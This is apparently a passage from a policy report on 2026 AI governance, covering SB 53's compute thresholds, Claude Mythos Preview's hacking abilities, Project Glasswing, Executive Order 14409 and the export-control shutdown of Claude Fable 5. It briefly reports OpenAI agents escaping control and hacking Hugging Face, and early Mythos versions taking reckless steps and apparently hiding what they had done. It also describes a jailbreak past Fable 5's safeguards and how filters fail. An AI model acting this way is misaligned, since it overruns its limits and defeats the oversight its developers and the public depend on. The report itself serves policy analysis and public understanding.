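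SB 53 also failed to cover the most serious incident of its first year, the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Scott Wiener, the senator behind the law, called the omission a mistake. He was also behind SB 1047, a broader bill that Newsom vetoed before signing SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but changed its position in August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

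Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued the company under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If so, even a formal investigation gave the state little of the evidence it needed to verify OpenAI's claims.

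One remedy would be to put independent auditors inside the companies. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes a December 2026 proposal to do this. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting outside evaluators with access similar to that of their own staff. A legal duty would also bind companies that have made no such commitment.

### Frontier models below the threshold

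In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, which puts them below the threshold. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the company's training losses. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, adds that many of the models took far fewer operations.

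Under SB 53, reinforcement learning counts towards a model's total training compute, so Anthropic's figure would be misleading if it left that stage out. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes it, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

Later training also counts. If a company trains a model with 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and then adds 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> of reinforcement learning, the total is 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so the company can release the model without a report. If it later trains the same model for another 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the total reaches 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> and the new version is a frontier model. But the definition doesn't mention computation spent on experiments or on producing artificial training data, both of which can make the final training more efficient.

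The law may still cover Anthropic despite its disclosure. A single model above the threshold makes its developer a frontier developer, and Anthropic said only that "most" of its 2026 models were below it. A commenter on the LessWrong post guesses that the Mythos and Fable models were above it. The law also covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, so a company that has done so remains covered even if more efficient training keeps its next model below the threshold.

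SB 53 leaves a gap for models below its training-compute threshold. Anthropic need not publish a release report for a Claude model below it, however capable the model is, and the law encourages but doesn't require reporting of incidents involving that model. The whistleblower rules are broader and cover dangers from any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes. The law would not cover a new company at all if it never crossed the threshold. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer may in future be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a single training run.

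Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had warned that such thresholds would fail if companies found other ways to improve their models. He also explained that they were appealing because, while progress depended on ever larger training runs, regulators could monitor a few rich companies by tracking their chips and energy, and leave everyone else alone.

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold, and Anthropic has called for one of 10<sup>25</sup> operations since June 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish's view that relying on the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes the company trains its models more efficiently.

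David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would burden smaller companies and favour richer ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his estimate that leading models use about 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a hundred times more. Anthropic's disclosure a few days later showed that this estimate is far too high for most of its models. But Sacks is right about small companies in the long run, because more of them will cross any fixed threshold, including the EU's, as computation gets cheaper. Keeping SB 53's revenue test would spare them the heavier duties.

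Another option is to measure a model directly. Pretraining loss, the loss after the first stage of training, is available before reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using it to help companies decide when to slow down. Kaplan's objections to that plan would also apply to a legal threshold. The figures below, which 机器之心 took from his article, compare OpenAI models' loss with their scores on an Anthropic index that combines many tests.

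| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule covering models with a loss below 0.89 would include GPT-4.5 but miss the more capable o3, which gained most of its advantage from reinforcement learning. A company could also easily manipulate its model's loss to look worse, at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for a low loss. But it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results to look weaker on a broad set of tests.

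Scores on such tests are a closer measure of what regulators care about, but they are available only after training and depend on how hard the testers try. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether outsiders can check that the law applies to a developer, and whether the developer can tell this before training, which would be hard if the definitions relied on test scores.

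*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a California bill, introduced in December 2026, that would cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A company knows its spending before it trains its next model, and an auditor can check the accounts. The bill would cover an efficient developer like Anthropic without burdening start-ups. It would miss a company that built a frontier model cheaply, for instance by copying a competitor's, so the state would still need a way to add developers whose models turned out to be dangerous.

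## Claude Mythos Preview and the US executive order of June 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to sell it to the public, largely because it was so good at breaking into software. The company's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes a programme of the same name that let selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in their own code before attackers had a comparable model. California's SB 53 would have allowed a general release that day, as long as Anthropic published a report. Anthropic's own safety policy didn't require the restriction either, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the model.

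The federal government had no settled procedure for such a model. Over the next eight weeks, officials objected to Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access, and President Trump called off the signing of an executive order, then signed a revised version.

### What the model could do

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a program that uses it. Earlier models had become good at finding vulnerabilities but could rarely write exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares how often two models could exploit known vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs programs on web pages. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working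 exploits.

The Firefox test was easier than a real attack because it left out the browser's sandbox, an outer layer of protection. In a formal version of the test with 250 attempts, almost every success relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models.

Carlini and colleagues also searched for unknown flaws. They put a program and its source code on a system cut off from the internet and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check, continuing until it had a bug report or gave up. Many copies worked at once on different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system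 known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely.

Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. A model can do nearly all the work of writing an exploit, whereas the beginners in Hong and colleagues' biology trial still had to grow the cells themselves.

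According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to hack. The ability came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. This makes the ability hard to regulate with rules based on a company's intentions. A rule for models built for hacking would not have covered Mythos Preview, and a developer could hardly remove the ability without making the model worse at programming.

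Britain's AISI tested the model separately. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the model finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten.

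Neither simulation had active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI could not tell how the model would perform against well-defended networks.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on these tests, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. The evidence that it is better at finding flaws is weaker. Glasswing's members reported far more flaws than before, but they were also spending far more on looking for them, and older models might have found many of the same ones. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, and raised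 four false alarms.

The security expert Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and calls Project Glasswing a "fantastic PR move". He doesn't account for the exploits Mythos develops, which Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) give as one of the main reasons for restricting the model in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*.

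### How the restricted access worked

Eleven organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, joined Anthropic in launching Project Glasswing. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model through Anthropic's API or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

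The terms limited members to cybersecurity work, so the company behind the furniture shop's chat app could not have built it on Mythos Preview. Anthropic could therefore have withdrawn the model without breaking ordinary products.

Software monitored the members' requests for three kinds of possible misuse:

- activities that are almost never harmless, such as making computer worms
- risky activities with some legitimate uses, such as writing exploits
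- common activities that could still do harm, such as looking for vulnerabilities

Anthropic blocked none of these requests because it wanted trusted defenders to use the model's full abilities. In a model for the general public, it planned to block the first kind and, in most cases, the second.

According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, a small group from a private chat channel got into the restricted model on launch day through a contractor's systems by guessing the model's web address. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no effect on its core systems.

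### The dispute over 70 more organisations

The government wanted more access for itself. On April 17, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed the model at the White House. The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). By the end of the month, however, it opposed Anthropic's plan to give access to about 70 more organisations, for a total of about 120 (The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*).

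Officials had two objections, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic's Mythos Expansion*. The first was that more users would mean more chances of misuse, and the launch-day incident had already shown that the model was hard to contain. They also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing capacity and feared that new users would slow the service for government agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems, was already using the model, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that "compute is not a constraint" and that talks about adding organisations were continuing (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026)).

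Anthropic and the US government already distrusted each other. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

The objection about capacity is weaker than the one about misuse, since a provider can reserve computing power for its most important customers. But the risk of misuse has to be set against the harm of leaving more organisations undefended. The public could not see how officials weighed the two. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser quoted in Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), describes governing AI case by case through back channels as "opaque and essentially lawless".

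Anthropic announced a much larger expansion five weeks later, on June 2, the day Trump signed the executive order. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the company was admitting about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, after working with the government for several weeks, and that each organisation first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

### The abandoned draft

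Concern about models such as Mythos led the administration to draft an order on AI and cybersecurity in May. In a leaked draft, quoted in PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order*, the government invited developers to give it access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before "other trusted partners" received them. Trump was due to sign the order in front of technology executives on May 21, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington.

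Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Trump had spoken in the previous day with his AI adviser David Sacks, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. Sacks had reportedly passed on a fear within the industry that a voluntary review could become a licensing system, although the draft order already ruled out mandatory licences.

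Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the draft was about as mild as a serious response to the danger could be. They accepted that a company that took part might release its model later than one that didn't, and that officials who helped to choose early users could favour some firms over others. But they argued that without an agreed procedure, the government would probably overreact after a serious attack.

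Trump signed the revised order twelve days later, without a ceremony. It cut the maximum period of government access from 90 days to 30. According to CyberScoop, Sacks called the revision "a game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their models.

The dates of Mythos Preview's release support him on this point. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on February 24, 42 days before the Glasswing announcement, which left time for a 30-day review. A full 90-day review would have had to begin on January 7, before the early version was available inside the company, or it would have delayed the defenders' access by about seven weeks.

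### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls the models it concerns "covered frontier models". It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) until August 1 to develop a classified process for measuring a model's hacking ability. After consulting CISA and White House officials, the NSA's director decides which models are covered.

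A test of ability is less crude than the European and Californian compute thresholds, but this one covers only hacking. A model that could help beginners make a biological virus would not be covered if it were bad at hacking.

Because the test is secret, developers can't train a model to look weak on its questions, and attackers can't learn from it what to try. But according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, developers may not know in advance whether their models are covered, and the public can't comment on the criteria. The firm adds that foreign developers may hesitate to hand a model to an American intelligence agency. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) points out that the order also gives no role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian office that already tested frontier models by agreement with their developers.

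Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is developing is covered. It can also give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", subject to protections for its trade secrets, and it can choose those partners together with the government.

The order counts the 30 days back from the date the partners get access, although Associated Press' *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026) describes them as a period before public release. The order envisages the government getting a model first, then the partners (selected defenders), and then the public. It doesn't say what happens if a developer skips the partners and releases a model directly to the public. It also gives officials no power to extend the review or demand changes if they find something alarming.

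Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This only stops officials from using section 3 to create a licence. Section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and within weeks of the order the government required Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos Preview's successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

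The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury is to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate finding and fixing flaws. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says it is unclear how the government will fund this work, because the order relies on existing budgets. It adds that the voluntary reviews could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the review period is too short to find the risks.

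### What defenders gained, and who was left out

By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, according to the company's first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

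Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects.

| Stage | Serious flaws in open-source projects |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported | 6,202 |
| People had checked | 1,752 |
| Of these, turned out to be real | 1,587 |
| Of these, turned out to be serious as well | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had told the maintainers about | 530 |
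| Maintainers had patched | 75 |

Only 14% of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had disclosed had a patch. Some of the 530 had not been checked by anyone, because certain maintainers preferred to get reports straight away. Anthropic expected more patches soon, since maintainers normally have 90 days, and it may have missed some that they made quietly. But several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked the company to slow down. Schneier is right that almost none of the flaws had been patched. Anthropic's decision to withhold the details of unpatched flaws is sensible, but it makes the company's figures hard to check.

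Organisations outside Project Glasswing also benefited. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, everyone who installs the update is safer, including hospitals outside the programme. But those hospitals may also run old or specialised software that no member was checking. Power, water and healthcare companies were poorly represented in the first group. Even after the June expansion, only about 200 organisations had access, while Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

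The defenders' head start was also short. By May, AISI had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, as often as the first version of Mythos Preview. About four months after the Glasswing announcement, Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which finished the same simulation once in ten attempts in a test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Kimi K3 completed fewer steps on average than the best American models (17 against 28.5), but nobody can recall its published weights or restrict them to defenders.

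### What a small group of users cannot reveal

Early use can reveal problems that tests miss. Anthropic's staff, the first users of Mythos Preview, saw early versions occasionally take reckless measures to finish a difficult task and, in rare cases, apparently hide what they had done. Glasswing's members then showed what the model could do with large, real programs, and how much work its reports would create for the people who had to fix those programs.

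But Anthropic had chosen the members because they were trustworthy and restricted them to one kind of work, so they had little reason to discover what the model could do in biology, fraud or persuasion. Users with no particular plan can discover a lot, as in Ganguli and colleagues' example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game that players got to discuss any subject. Two hundred organisations are also unlikely to come across the very rare failures that appear only in mass use.

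The programme revealed even less about safeguards. The filters didn't block members, so members had no need to get around them. Their good behaviour therefore can't show how well the filters would stop a determined attacker, or how often they would refuse harmless requests from ordinary programmers. Anthropic planned to find this out by first trying new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model. This was a reasonable substitute, although attackers have less reason to break into a weaker model.

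On June 2, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other company had developed safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview to everyone. A week later it released its next model in two forms. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5 as the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners. In October the company moved Glasswing's members into a permanent programme with three levels of access, and other security teams can also apply to join.

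## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later it switched the model off for all customers, because the US Commerce Department had forbidden the company to serve foreigners and it could not tell which users were foreign. The model returned on July 1. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the shutdown was the first time the US government had used export controls to take a commercial AI product, rather than hardware, off the market. Executive Order 14409 had set up only voluntary reviews, so officials turned to export law.

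### Three days on sale

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AISI, private companies and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours in the weeks before the launch trying to bypass the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5, the version for trusted partners. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that bypasses the safeguards for a wide range of forbidden tasks, but Anthropic warned at the launch that somebody probably would eventually.

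A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government about the launch several times and officials did not object (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Another person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, iTnews).

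On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and resells its models. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. on Friday, according to Axios' source at the company, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", which it did not explain.

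A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., while the models were still running. Lutnick required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

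Anthropic carried out the order in less than five hours, which was possible because it had never published the weights. The government made its decision about a day after Amazon's first call, which left officials little time to check whether Amazon's finding was as serious as it sounded.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Lutnick's letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, but didn't explain how they might use them. David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, gave a fuller account in a post the next day, described in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had broken through the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's hacking abilities, and that Anthropic's chief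 executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to repair the fault or withdraw the model. Sacks described the order as a reluctant last resort and said Anthropic had put its product ahead of safety.

Officials may have had another reason. The news site Semafor, cited by Tom's Hardware, reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak, and that the company already blocked access from inside China.

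Anthropic agrees that Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. But the company says the flaws were minor and already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, down to Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

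Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, but its claim is specific enough for others to check. The company shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report.

However, the government's concern doesn't depend entirely on what Amazon's researchers obtained. The model behind Fable 5's filters was much better at hacking than GPT-5.5, so a gap in those filters could be dangerous even if the first answers to get through were harmless. Officials needed to know whether the gap would also let dangerous answers through, and Lutnick's letter contained no evidence that it would.

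The two sides also disagree about Anthropic's conduct on Friday. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company showed a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access. Anthropic's side says the company had 90 minutes and no details. Asking for evidence before shutting down a product is reasonable, but a short pause would also have done little harm compared with what followed. In *The Once And Future Fable #2*, Zvi Mowshowitz largely sides with Anthropic but warns against assuming that the company will be right next time.

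Politics made the government's motives harder to judge. Anthropic was already in court over being labeled a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Hegseth, who had applied the label, publicly celebrated the export order. Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When lawmakers asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and new safeguards for Fable 5 and found both extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is hard to see how CAISI's work justified the order.

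### How a ban on foreigners reached everyone

Lutnick described a danger from the intelligence services of a few countries, but his letter applied to every foreign national, including people from allied countries and people living in the United States without permanent residence. Anthropic then had to cut off Americans too, although the letter didn't forbid them to use the models.

ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability* explains that blocking users by country is easier than blocking them by nationality. A provider can estimate where a request comes from by its internet address, but can't determine the user's citizenship that way. An API makes the problem worse because the provider deals with the developer, not the people who use the product. Even if Anthropic checked the passports of everyone at the furniture shop's software company, it would still not know which customer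 was typing.

With more notice, Anthropic could have kept serving some business customers if they promised in writing to let only US citizens and permanent residents use the model. But the letter took effect immediately, and the risk of criminal penalties gave Anthropic good reason not to guess which customers it could keep serving.

The order was also imprecise about which models it covered. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale although, by Anthropic's account, it could do everything that Amazon's report described. An official told Axios that other models did not threaten national security because they were below Mythos's level, and that any model at that level would have to go through the administration. A rule based on a model's overall ability is defensible, but officials could have applied it before June 9 because Anthropic had told them about the launch in advance.

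### The return and the new filter

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26 he let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he reserved the right to change the list at any time and that Fable 5 remained restricted. The list included more than 100 US companies and institutions, according to a source cited in Fatimah's *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026), but the administration did not disclose how it had chosen them. OpenAI's Sam Altman, whose company was limiting the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, wrote that he did not object to extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

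On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him saying that BIS had evaluated the risks "now presented" by the models. Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day.

The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers while the main model is working. It targets the technique in Amazon's report and, according to Anthropic, blocks it in more than 99% of cases. The classifier passes blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and notifies the user.

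A filter that blocks 99% of attempts can still fail against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, a person who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic may notice repeated attempts, since it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse. It also says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The new filter makes one technique less reliable, but Anthropic doubts that any model can resist every jailbreak.

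Classifiers have to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones that look similar. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and the new classifier flags even more of them during ordinary coding and debugging. For example, a programmer who asks why a payment page crashes might get an answer from Opus 4.8 because the question resembles a search for security flaws. Anthropic did not publish how often this happens, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new classifier prevents enough harm to justify the inconvenience.

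The company also promised to give government testers earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to inform officials of significant jailbreaks, provide computing power for government research, and monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

Anthropic is also drafting a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four criteria:

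- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can already do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn the result into an attack
- how easily other people could discover the technique

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the others, because Anthropic officials had described it to the administration as relatively simple. An agreed scale could have given both sides something to discuss on June 12 besides whether the company was being serious. Testers would still have to establish what a jailbreak can do, which is difficult in a single afternoon.

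### The law behind the letter

The Export Administration Regulations govern the goods, software and technical knowledge that American companies may send abroad. BIS administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends privately to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation usually needs. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Commerce Department has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters usually concern particular buyers, whereas the letter to Anthropic covered most of the world's population.

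Kessler confirmed at the July hearing that other departments had not reviewed the letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but he said BIS doesn't need their approval to impose a licence requirement by letter.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries. The law firm thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give that concern some factual basis. But it knows of no earlier case in which BIS applied this provision to every foreign person, regardless of their country or plans.

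The other ground is section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four House members from both parties asked whether the department had carried out the interagency consultation and given the public notice that the section requires. They also asked what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

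The ban on serving foreigners inside the United States relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil as an export to that person's home country. Under this rule, an engineer in California who shows a controlled chip design to a French colleague has exported it to France. The rule applies only if there has been a "release", and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether answering a prompt counts as one.

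Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that the government might be trying to control.

| What counts as the export | Whom the control would reach | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who can handle the files | API customers never receive the weights |
| Particular answers | Foreign users who receive controlled technical information | The letter named no such information and covered every answer |
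| Any use of the running model | All foreign users | BIS has not treated remote use of software as an export |

The government's best argument is that a model's answers can contain what the regulations call technology, meaning information needed to develop, produce or use certain items. A separate article in Just Security gives the example of someone in a restricted country who gets an American model to write code for guiding a missile. Useful knowledge would then leave the United States even though the model's weights stayed there. Since a provider cannot know in advance which conversations will produce controlled information, the government could argue that it had to stop all of them until the filters worked.

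The government could also cite distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. With enough API access, a foreign laboratory might copy some of the model's abilities without seeing the weights. Anthropic would find this argument hard to dismiss, because it has complained that Chinese laboratories do this.

BIS's past positions are the main argument on the other side. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, the bureau said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In a 2016 rule it added that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. The deemed-export rule also leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can, with effort, partly reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation takes similar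 effort, so according to the Harvard Law Review there is little reason to treat it differently. Congress also seems to have assumed that BIS lacked this power, since in January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use.

BIS has a stronger legal case with Anthropic's foreign staff who work directly with the weights than with customers who only send prompts. The argument about answers is serious, but it supports banning particular kinds of answer, whereas the letter restricted the models themselves. Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter became public, called the legal framework plausible. Harvard Law Review, which had the text, called its basis "novel and uncertain".

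Other laws might not have worked better. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the statute behind them exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control based on technical criteria, so that every developer would know which abilities worried the government. Publishing a control would have taken longer than sending a letter, but it would have applied equally to Anthropic's competitors.

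### The case that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23. In *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. The company's platform depends on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and said the department had gone beyond the 2018 act. The company also argued that the models or their answers were informational materials, which the government could not restrict in this way.

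Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a company cannot catch up once its competitors move ahead. This is probably exaggerated, since Legion could still use Anthropic's other models and its competitors had lost Fable 5 too. But the letter clearly covered Legion's Canadian developers, which made Legion a better plaintiff than an American company that had lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users the letter covered.

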